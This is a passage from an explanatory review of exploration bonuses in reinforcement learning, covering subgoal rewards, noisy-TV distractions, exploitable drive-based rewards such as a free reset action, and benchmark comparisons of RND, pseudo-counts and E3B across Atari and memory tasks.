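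This shows that the networks could learn the task and that the missing rewards had stopped them. It is weaker evidence about subgoals, because the three methods without subgoals also succeeded. Once the designer rewards the crossings, the agents no longer have to discover them. The explanation that MASER and HAVEN need rewarded subgoals fits their formulas, but the settings may also have contributed. The agents' rate of random actions fell from 100 to 5 per cent in the first 50,000 steps, which left little random exploration for the rest of training.

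The value estimates in this game may have dropped near the lasers instead of staying flat, because untrained agents often die there. A reward for rising value would then push agents away from this bottleneck before they learned to cross it.

In the delay experiment, later rewards led to worse policies. The experiment used the VDN method on a smaller map with two lasers, with 30 runs for each delay. The agents could see how long ago each crossing had happened, so they could tell which rewards were still due. If time ran out, they received any outstanding rewards immediately. Delay may also put HAVEN at a disadvantage, because it spreads its added reward evenly over several moves, but the experiment did not test that.

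Molinghen and Lenaerts also tried finding bottlenecks from the map alone, with a method adapted from L-Cut. This method avoids the circular problem because it needs no reward. On a simple map with one doorway, it worked very well for one agent, less clearly for two, and not at all for three. The number of joint positions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a team rarely returns to exactly the same state, and the resulting map of states has too few connections to reveal a doorway.

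### Rewards for improving the value function

Another approach rewards the agent for visiting places where its value estimates are improving, whether or not those values are high. *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration* (Şimşek and Barto, 2006) considers an agent that has a practice period, in which its rewards don't matter, to learn a policy that will do well afterwards.

Ideally, each step would earn the resulting improvement in the agent's policy. These improvements would add up to the difference between the final policy and the first one, so the agent that earned the most would finish with the best policy. But the agent can't measure the true quality of its policy, so the program uses its estimates:

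added reward = −0.005 + Σ [Vᵐᵃˣₜ(s) − Vᵐᵃˣₜ₋₁(s)]

Vᵐᵃˣₜ(s) is the highest estimate for state s up to time t, and the sum covers all states. If an update raises one state's highest estimate from 0.30 to 0.35, the added reward for that step is 0.045. If no state's highest estimate rises, the added reward is −0.005. The agent keeps one value function for the task and another for this added reward, and only the second controls its behaviour during practice.

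In 30 runs in a maze with several exits worth different amounts, the method learned a good task policy sooner than acting at random or always taking the least-tried action. The agent stayed in regions where values were improving and spread the value of the exit rewards back through the maze. In a two-room grid, another agent practised going to the doorway before it began the main task. It needed much less practice than the alternatives to get the full benefit of the skill, and with the skill it never did worse than an agent using only single moves.

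Before the agent finds an exit, no estimate rises and every step earns −0.005. This penalty still encourages exploration, because the values start at zero and each attempt lowers the value of the action taken, so the agent prefers actions it has tried less. The penalty works similarly to a count bonus until there is some improvement to reward.

The method also depends on low initial estimates. Şimşek and Barto assume that a rising estimate means the agent has learned something true. But a mistaken increase produces the same reward, and the agent does not lose that reward when the mistake is later corrected, because the program keeps the highest estimate.

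### A learned reward with a count bonus

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) addresses the circular problem by adding an ordinary count bonus and a reward function learned during training to the task reward. If an action leads to more task reward than the agent expected from that state, the program increases the learned reward for that action relative to the alternatives. The program can't start learning this reward function until the agent finds some task reward.

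The EXPLORS method comes with a proof for a simplified learner in a corridor. The agent starts in the middle, with the goal n₁ squares to the right and a dead end n₂ squares to the left. The table gives the number of time steps needed to learn the best policy, with the numbers worked out for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| Added reward | Time steps needed | For n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
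| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Count bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

With the learned reward alone, learning time has the same exponential lower bound as with no added reward. Adding the learned reward to the count bonus cuts learning time by a further factor of 20. The count bonus gets the agent to the goal, and the learned reward then helps it learn the whole route quickly.

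Devidze and colleagues tested EXPLORS in a corridor like this one, a four-room grid, and a task in which the agent must pick the right key before going to the goal. It outperformed five alternatives, including each of its two parts alone. Some versions of these tasks had a distractor, a place that gave a reward of 0.01, while the goal gave 1. In the key task with a distractor, three methods that learned a reward without a count bonus did worse than using no added reward. Such methods can reinforce whichever reward the agent finds first, which may be the distractor's. EXPLORS isn't guaranteed to avoid this, because its learned reward is not potential-based. The tests were also all in small environments.

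### Learning the way to every goal

A value function for one distant goal is flat until the agent reaches it, but one that covers many goals can learn from every episode. If an agent aims for one corner of a maze and ends up in another, the program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the second corner and learn from it.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, use this to choose subgoals. The function V(s, g) estimates minus the number of steps from state s to goal g. The program trains several networks to estimate it, takes their average as V, and uses their standard deviation σ as a measure of uncertainty. It then scores every place g the agent has reached before:

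w[V(s₀, g) + σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − w)[V(g, g\*) + σ(g, g\*)]

Here s₀ is the start, g\* is the main goal, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The first bracket raises the score of places that the agent can reach but has not mastered, and the second raises the score of places that seem or might be close to the main goal. The agent heads for the place with the highest score and then moves at random until the episode ends.

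For example, suppose place A is 10 steps from the start and an estimated 40 from the goal, place B is 20 from the start and an estimated 25 from the goal, and σ is 2 for both. With w = 0.1, A scores −35.0 and B scores −22.5, so the agent heads for B. With w = 0.9, A scores −11.0 and B scores −18.5, so it heads for A. The program raises w when the agent misses too many of its subgoals and lowers it when the agent reaches too many, to keep the share it reaches near half.

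Directed exploration matters more in spaces with more dimensions. A square with 10 cells along each side has 100 cells, but a six-dimensional cube with sides of the same length has a million. In random mazes, methods that ignored direction eventually succeeded in two dimensions but always failed in more than three, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. Over ten runs per task, DISCOVER also learned faster than other goal-selection methods to steer a four-legged robot through a maze and to move a cube with a robotic arm. Methods that relied on curiosity rewards without subgoals failed even on easier versions of these tasks.

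The agent has to estimate the distance to the main goal before it has ever reached it, so it relies on the network to generalise from the places it knows. Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that an agent too confident in these estimates may head the wrong way and never reach the goal. The uncertainty terms reduce this risk by making the agent keep trying other directions. In their experiments, an agent that chose subgoals by direction alone solved only much easier tasks than the full method did.

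They also prove that the number of episodes needed grows with the distance to the goal and does not depend on the size of the whole space. But the proof assumes that the true values are a linear function of known features, and that each episode gives unbiased information about the distance from the subgoal to the main goal. A neural network that learns from its own earlier estimates does not generally meet these conditions. Its errors can be systematic, and if all the networks in the ensemble make the same mistake, σ will be small even though their estimates are wrong.

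## What do agents do when the bonus becomes the objective?

To see what a bonus encourages, researchers can train an agent on it alone, with no task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) did this in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, using a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. In most of the games, the agents' scores rose anyway. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the screen harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening pattern, so the agent broke bricks and stayed alive. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator stopped responding and began cycling through background colours at random.

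Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new things along the route to success, so that seeking novelty also raises the score. They then built an environment where seeking novelty would not raise the score.

### The noisy television

The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received the prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

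Burda and colleagues next put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

A bonus for prediction error never runs out when the outcome is random, as with a coin toss. Suppose the bonus is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. If a TV switches among eight equally likely channels, an agent that knows these probabilities exactly still earns 3 bits on every switch, while it earns 0 in a corridor it can predict perfectly. Burda and colleagues point out that the error can also be permanent in an environment that isn't random, if the predictor is too simple or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

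One of the two bonuses tested used features from an inverse model, which are meant to leave out whatever the agent's actions don't affect. This didn't help, because changing the channel was one of the agent's actions.

### Uncertainty that learning can remove

The agent's uncertainty about what it will see next has two parts, and prediction error combines them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the agent learns.

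Caron and colleagues separate them by comparing several models that all fit the data so far:

removable uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Suppose one model is certain that a button will open a door and another is certain that it won't. Their average prediction is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the removable uncertainty is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For a television that shows one of two channels at random, both models predict 50:50, so the removable uncertainty is 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the agent gets no bonus for watching.

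Another remedy is to reward learning progress, an idea that *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. A recent version is Learning Progress Monitoring, from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

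expected log error before the update − log error now

If the error on a learnable step falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the bonus is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the error on the television stays at 0.25, the bonus is 0.

Hou and colleagues tested this in a version of Mountain Car with an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

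| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise hurt the learning-progress bonus the least, but the bonus reduced exploration somewhat when there was no noise. Its lead over the ensemble with noise was also small compared with the variation between runs. In a 3D maze, the method visited the most places when a wall showed random pixels and when one action replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, another method visited very slightly more places.

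A bonus that ignores randomness can still reward an agent for learning useless things. A television that plays a thousand recorded films is predictable in principle, so an agent could keep making progress by memorising them. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity. An agent that collects information indiscriminately may spend its whole life learning facts irrelevant to its task.

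### The alarm and the random display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* ignores the learning process and examines the best possible policy for each of several bonuses, using the machine with an alarm and a random display. The alarm rings at most once, after an unknown delay. On the first step, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with the display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then shows only zeros. When the agent plays, it chooses the digit, 0 or 1, and the machine picks one of two colours at random. In both modes, the agent then sees the display and the alarm on alternate steps.

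Inspection is strictly more informative than playing with the display. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so playing with it teaches nothing, and an agent that inspects could imitate it by tossing a coin to choose the colour. If the agent plays instead, it can never be sure what inspection would have shown, because an alarm that has been silent for any length of time might still ring.

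| Score to maximise | Best first choice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Play | Any fixed period of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Play | Any discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Any such discount factor, or the long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect | Any fixed period, or any such discount factor |

The count bonus, applied here with a pseudo-count, gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth sighting of an observation. There are four possible observations, one for each combination of digit and colour, and the alarm signal reuses two of them. After inspection, at most two observations in the agent's life can differ from 0, so the bonus totals at most about 16 over 64 steps. An agent that plays and always chooses the digit 1 sees each colour about 16 times and the silent alarm 31 times, for a total of about 23. If the agent sums the bonus forever without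 discounting, every policy's total is infinite, so inspection and play tie.

The surprise bonus gives 2 bits for the first step in either mode. After that, it gives 1 bit for each random colour on the active display and nothing for the zeros shown after inspection. At γ = 0.9, the colours add about 4.7 bits to the return.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. Choosing the digit gives the agent 1 bit of influence over the display but none over the alarm, so playing earns an average of half a bit per step. Inspecting earns nothing on average. Here playing attracts the agent because it offers control, and it would still do so if the colours were not random.

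Information gain measures how much the agent's uncertainty about the alarm falls. The calculation uses a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, while an agent that plays has to learn from the silence. With a deadline or discounting, inspection is better because the agent learns sooner. Without either, the two choices tie, because after ten silent alarm steps the chance of a later ring is about 0.1 per cent and keeps shrinking. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities, gives the same results.

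Some scores based on beliefs are unreliable, though. One adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. It favours inspecting the alarm, but fails when the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or only three of them one at a time. Each bit learned separately changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three scores 3, while learning all four together scores only 1.875. Information gain correctly scores learning all four higher, at 4 bits compared with 3.

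These proofs are about optimal policies for each bonus alone, with no training runs and no task reward. They therefore don't show how often a real agent would choose the display, or how large a task reward would change that choice.

### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents on a reward whose best policy does solve the task, and most of them still failed.

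The added reward was modelled on biological drives such as hunger. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew slightly at each step, up to a maximum of 1, and the matching event reduced it. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, which was 0.75 at the start. At each step, the added reward was the amount by which the drive fell, so it was negative if the drive rose. Over an episode, these rewards add up to 0.75 minus the final drive, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total, with or without discounting.

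The main task was DoorKey, a grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small increments. Some had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using this action immediately gives a reward of 0.75. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, using it again ten steps later gives only 3 × (10/160)², or about 0.01.

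The task was learned in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In an easier task with a key and a locked door, all 20 runs without the reset action succeeded, and none of the 20 with it did.

Solving DoorKey was still the best policy. An episode that fails earns no task reward, so its return can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer calculated that pressing reset once or twice and taking the shortest route to the goal had a discounted return of at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. This calculation is for an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven area. However, agents with the same view usually learned the task when there was no reset action, so the limited view is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures.

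The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than the one step in seven expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15 per cent of episodes. This was enough to collect 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum added reward.

Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already kept the needs low, and that the frequent small rewards for pressing outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal. This explanation is untested, but it fits the training records. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it but failed in the end, only seven had partly learned the task and then lost what they had learned.

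### Searching for drives automatically

Since a person had designed that reward, Metoyer (2026) investigated whether an automatic search would find a safer one in a follow-up study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. The study used four generic drives: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing the state of a door or box. Each drive had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a refill rate, so 12 numbers defined a complete reward.

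One search drew 120 rewards at random, and another chose 120 using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates around those that have scored well. Each reward was used to train three agents on DoorKey and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. Each search's three best rewards were then each used to train ten new agents per task, making 1,560 training runs in all.

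The learning score was the success rate averaged over all of training, so both faster and more reliable learning raised it. Metoyer took the best reward from each search and used it to train 20 new agents on each of the two tasks and on KeyCorridorS3R2, which the searches had never used.

| Added reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 | KeyCorridorS3R2 runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
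| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Episodic novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Three needs, designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on the new task, but the hand-designed reward did far better. Its designer had chosen the events that mattered for that task, which were picking up the key and opening the initially locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward used generic events, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Task knowledge is therefore a likely reason for its success on the new task. It may also have helped that its need to open a door refilled, so the agent could be rewarded for opening doors more than once per episode. The corresponding CMA-ES drive gave only one reward per episode, and in a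 corridor with several doors, the agent might use it up on the wrong one.

The more sophisticated search had no clear advantage on the tasks used for searching. Its best candidates scored lower when Metoyer retested them with new agents, which suggests luck had inflated their original scores. One-time rewards for pickups and for door or box changes seem to matter most, and 120 random draws are enough to find several combinations with these rewards.

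Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a free reset action. The learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. This score was below the 0.286 for agents with no added reward, though that comparison used different random seeds. The searches could not test whether agents would exploit the reward by resetting, because the reset action had not yet been added. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search.

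### Paying more, or being easier to learn

In some of these failures, the wrong behaviour earns more training reward than the intended one, so the optimum has changed. In others it earns less, and learning has stalled. The table below compares the two behaviours' returns under the training reward.

| Trained reward | Return from the wrong behaviour | Return from the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
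| Count bonus on the alarm machine, 64 steps | about 23 | at most about 16 |
| Three needs with a free reset action | at most 0.75 | at least 1.46 |
| Three needs that grow quickly, no reset action | −0.94 on average | at least 0.97 |

In the last row, the needs grew by 1/20 per step. In nine of ten runs, agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, although this left their other two needs almost completely unmet. When the needs grew by only 1/40 per step, the behaviour depended on a PPO setting that rescales the feedback in each batch. With rescaling on, 9 of 20 agents repeated the pickups and 11 solved the task. With it off, all 20 solved the task without repeating the pickups. The reward was the same in both cases, so the repeated pickups must have come from the learning process.

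A different bonus in the same study gave a fixed reward every time an event occurred. All 20 agents exploited it, picking up objects about 297 times per episode for a total added reward of about 77. Even discounted at γ = 0.99, a steady reward at that rate adds up to about 12, while solving the task yields at most 1, so the bonus had changed which behavior was optimal.

The searched reward is a case where learning failed, because reaching the goal earns more than failing. Its drives limit a failed episode to a return of 0.64, while pressing reset once and then taking 26 steps to the goal has a discounted return of about 1.4. None of the 200 sampled DoorKey layouts needed a longer route. The noisy television is harder to classify because, although some agents did settle on the task, Burda and colleagues did not calculate whether watching the television would have earned more.

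### Bounded and fading bonuses

A low enough limit on an added reward protects the best policy but does not always prevent these failures, despite the common claim that an added reward does little harm if it has a limit or fades as the agent learns. In DoorKey, abandoning the task earned less than completing it under the limit, but more under the unlimited bonus for repeated events. Agents with the reset action had the same limit and still failed. The limit capped the total added reward but did not make it harder to collect, and nearly random behaviour collected almost all of it.

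The reset experiments don't test bonuses that fade over training, because every episode reset the needs to 0.5 and made the full reward available again. There are good theoretical reasons to prefer bonuses that fade. Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus for information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulates, provided the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true environment. Lidayan and colleagues describe how to convert curiosity into potentials that don't reward an agent indefinitely for watching a noisy television.

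The bonus can take a long time to fade, however. For one class of models, Caron and colleagues give a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of dimensions, and α a measure of how smooth the environment is. With α = 2, halving the bonus at this rate takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in twenty.

Fading also can't undo a permanent choice. On the alarm machine, the count bonus for each observation shrinks towards zero, but an agent that chose the display on its first step can no longer inspect the machine. In DoorKey, a fading bonus would eventually leave the agent with only the task reward. Agents that had only the task reward from the beginning solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the three needs and no reset action solved it in all 20. Fading alone would probably not have restored that result.

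Penalizing the reset action worked better. With needs growing by 1/160 per step, Metoyer subtracted a fixed penalty for each press. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of solved runs only from 1 to 3 of 20, but with penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 runs were solved. After a reset, the needs must grow for about 9 steps before the reward for another press offsets a penalty of 0.01, and for about 29 steps to offset a penalty of 0.1. An agent pressing at random, about once every seven steps, would therefore lose far more with the larger penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed reset at least once per episode on average, but they also solved the task.

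## In which experiments did bonuses help, and in which did they hurt?

For several years, researchers judged new exploration bonuses largely by their scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but the comparisons were uneven. RND's best results took 1.97 billion frames, compared with 100 million for pseudo-counts, and the learning algorithms differed too. A higher score could have come from the bonus, the algorithm or the extra training.

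In 2020, Ali Taïga and colleagues published a fairer test. They combined each bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each combination for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. They tuned each bonus's weight on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual, and kept that weight for the other games. The table gives average final scores for six of the games.

| Game | Exploration | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM |
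|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | hard | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | hard | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Freeway | hard | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Pitfall! | hard | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 |
| Space Invaders | easy | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 |
| Seaquest | easy | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and RND reached about 5,000 points, more than six times the score of ε-greedy exploration. RND, the newer bonus, did not really improve on pseudo-counts. On the other hard games with sparse rewards, no bonus helped consistently, and on Gravitar they all did worse than ε-greedy. Across all the games, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Pseudo-counts raised the score by two thirds on Seaquest but nearly halved it on Space Invaders, and RND cut the score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675.

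A bonus had little chance to help in some of these games. In Freeway, ε-greedy was already close to its final score after 10 million frames, and in Pitfall! no method averaged above zero. The games were labelled hard because an older algorithm failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. Rainbow is stronger, partly because it can replay rare but important events more often. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this replay may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, though their experiments don't test this.

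Choosing new weights for pseudo-counts and RND using five other games still produced no general gain. Longer training did not help on the hard games either, except with RND on Montezuma's Revenge. RND kept improving on that game through 1 billion frames, while the other methods levelled off or declined.

### Other games, maps and observations

Some reported failures come from the way researchers implement a bonus. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, rebuilt eight bonuses with standard settings. Their version of RND reached a success rate of 82 per cent in a small task with a key and a door, where earlier work had reported zero. In Super Mario Bros, RND earned nothing unless the program normalized its inputs. However, in a larger version of the key task, another bonus's success rate fell from the 25 per cent reported earlier to 12 per cent.

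Yuan and colleagues also compared training on one maze with training on 200. In the single maze, an agent with only the task reward never found the goal, but agents with bonuses sometimes did. With 200 mazes, the agent without a bonus already reached the goal about half the time, and bonuses made no significant difference. Some of the 200 mazes had the goal close to the start, so the agent could learn from easy successes first. As in many of the Atari games, a bonus added little when the agent could find the task reward without it.

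Which bonus works better also depends on whether the environment stays the same across episodes. Henaff and colleagues found that RND did well and E3B did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge, which is the same in every episode. E3B did better than RND in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that puts the agent somewhere new each episode. Multiplying the two bonuses nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge but fell short of E3B in Habitat. These results come from only three runs each, but they fit the earlier finding that lifelong bonuses fail when the map keeps changing.

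How well a bonus works can also depend on the form of the agent's observations. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared four added rewards in small grid worlds. A count bonus explored best when the agent received a compact description of its surroundings. It did much worse with colour images, which the program had to compress into short codes before counting. A reward for choosing actions randomly was less affected by the switch to images, although it was not always the best option.

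Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, added useless objects to a simple task that every method they tested could solve. The agent had to walk through a series of rooms with no objects, one, three, or as many as would fit without blocking the way. All the methods did worse as the number of objects grew. Performance declined most with count bonuses and RND, because every new arrangement of objects counts as a new state. Only the researchers' own method, which rewards actions that rarely have an effect, still reached the exit consistently in the fullest rooms.

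### Three tests of exploration and memory

All these comparisons change the environment or the agent's observations. Malegaonkar and colleagues also kept a task fixed and changed only what the agent could learn from its reward. They used three small environments, six types of network and two bonuses, and ran training ten times for each combination they tested, for a total of 1,800 runs.

In MysteryPath, the invisible-path task from earlier, a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent can retrace the part it remembers and then explore further.

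In MemoryS13, the agent must choose the object at a junction that matches one near the start. Guessing works half the time. The agent sees only a three-by-three area around itself, so it has to go and look at the first object before heading to the junction.

In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and must repeat them in reverse order. Its actions don't affect which symbols it sees, so there is nothing to explore.

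Five of the six networks have a memory they update at every step, and the sixth has none. Of the five, GRU and LSTM are older designs with limited capacity, while RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer. The program calculated the bonus, either E3B or NovelD, from the current observation alone, not the network's memory. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agents succeeded, first without a bonus and then with E3B. Here, agents receive a reward only for success, except in TinyReproduce, which gives partial credit at the end of the episode.

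| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 → 18 | 50 → 92 | 90 → 90 |
| LSTM | 14 → 17 | 50 → 98 | 91 → 93 |
| RetNet | 16 → 56 | 49 → 91 | 0 → 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 → 63 | 76 → 97 | 33 → 31 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 → 34 | 86 → 76 | 1 → 1 |
| No memory | 6 → 0 | 35 → 50 | 0 → 0 |

In MysteryPath, the E3B bonus widened the gap between networks. The five networks with memory were within 6 percentage points of each other without a bonus, but GatedDeltaNet was 46 points ahead of LSTM with E3B. The agent has to remember a whole path, so discovering more of it helps only if the network can store the new part.

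In MemoryS13, the agent needs to remember only one object, which all five networks can do. E3B raised the success rates of GRU, LSTM and RetNet from the level of guessing to above 90 per cent. All 30 of their runs with E3B learned the task, compared with none of the 30 without a bonus. Mamba-2 usually learned the task without a bonus, and its apparent drop with E3B could be due to chance.

A simplified version of MemoryS13 shows why exploration was the obstacle. Suppose one of four possible first moves leads to the object and the other three lead straight to the junction. An agent that picks its first move at random will see the object a quarter of the time and guess otherwise, so it succeeds in 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5 per cent of episodes. Looking at the object first would always lead to success, but it brings no immediate reward. When the researchers widened the agent's view so that the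 object was easy to see, GRU's success rate rose from 50 to 69 per cent without any bonus.

Neither bonus made a meaningful difference in TinyReproduce. NovelD could not have made one, because the observation never changes while the agent repeats the symbols, so its bonus was zero.

### Four rewards for the same path

The most informative experiment added the bonuses to four rewards in MysteryPath. One rewarded only success, and another gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The other two combined the success reward with either the small penalty for leaving the path or the tiny reward for familiar tiles. The table gives RetNet's success rates.

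| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Success, with a penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, with a reward for familiar tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |

Under the progress reward, the agent learns which steps belong to the path. RetNet did better with this reward and no bonus than with E3B under any reward. With E3B added to the progress reward, RetNet lost 14 points, GRU, LSTM and Mamba-2 lost between 8 and 13, and GatedDeltaNet was almost unchanged. E3B therefore helped when the task reward gave the agent little information about the path, and mostly hurt when the reward was already enough for the agent to learn what to do.

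The penalty caused the stalled learning described earlier, in which agents stayed on known safe tiles until time ran out. They still moved at random among those tiles rather than settling into a fixed routine. In the training records for GRU and GatedDeltaNet, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from. With either bonus, the same networks first reached it within 10,000 steps.

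### Why reward density does not predict the effect

Reward density, or how often a reward arrives, does not by itself determine whether a bonus helps. The progress reward and the familiar-tile reward arrive equally often, but E3B lowered RetNet's success by 14 points with the progress reward and raised it by 48 points with the familiar-tile reward. If the bonus simply substituted for missing rewards, it should help when the task reward is rare and do little when it is frequent, so its effect should have been similar in both cases.

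Reward density doesn't predict whether bonuses help in the other environments either. In MysteryPath and MemoryS13, the agent gets the basic reward only when it succeeds, yet the bonus helped different networks. GRU gained 4 points in one and 42 in the other. In TinyReproduce, the researchers gave the same total reward either after each correct symbol or all at once at the end, and the bonuses made no meaningful difference in either case.

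The two frequent rewards differ greatly in size, which weakens the comparison between them. A step of progress earns 128 times as much as re-entering a familiar tile, so the progress reward may help partly because it is larger. The researchers could not simply make the two equal, because at 0.1 per familiar tile and γ = 0.995, an agent that kept revisiting tiles could have a return of up to 0.1/0.005 = 20, far more than the 1 for success, and the best policy would change. But size can't explain why RetNet did worse with the tiny reward for familiar tiles than with no extra reward.

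Malegaonkar and colleagues propose a different test, based on what a program would have to remember to calculate the reward. In MysteryPath with a reward for success only, the program needs to remember nothing because it can give 1 whenever the agent reaches the visible goal, even though the agent itself needs to know the path. In TinyReproduce, the program must remember the whole sequence to check which symbols are correct, so the reward directly trains the agent to remember it. The researchers prove these claims for simplified versions of the tasks, but how much a given network will gain from a bonus still has to be measured in experiments.

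### Whether the agent can keep what it finds

Bonuses most clearly harmed the network without memory. In MysteryPath, E3B almost eliminated its few successes, and every run with E3B did worse than every run without a bonus. NovelD did less harm, lowering the success rate from 6.2 to 4.1 per cent. Without a bonus, the agent occasionally reached the goal by wandering, but E3B drew it towards unfamiliar tiles instead.

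A limited memory causes a milder version of the same problem. In the version with the penalty, GRU agents with E3B left the path about 14 times per episode, twice as often as GatedDeltaNet agents, and succeeded much less often. Raising the E3B weight from 0.003 to 0.03 did not steadily improve GRU's results, whereas RetNet improved with each increase. A poorly chosen weight is therefore unlikely to explain GRU's small gain.

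Yuan and colleagues found that some bonuses did significantly worse with an LSTM than with a network that had no memory. They point out that an LSTM keeps track of the current episode, while most of the bonuses they tested are designed for exploration over the agent's whole lifetime. Malegaonkar and colleagues used episodic bonuses, which may be one reason all five of their networks with memory made at least small gains in MysteryPath.

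A bonus might also help by training the network to store better information. To test this, Malegaonkar and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from a network's memory, whether a neighbouring tile that the agent had already tried was on the path. They had predicted that E3B would make this easier. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet's success rate more than tripled, but the classifiers' accuracy score barely changed. For GRU and LSTM, the score fell slightly.

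This suggests that E3B gave the agents more useful experience without improving how they stored it. The evidence is weak, because the test used only two runs per setting and simple classifiers can miss information stored in a complicated form. A similar test in MemoryS13 was uninformative because the classifiers could identify the object almost perfectly even from an untrained network's memory.

### Every step or only first visits

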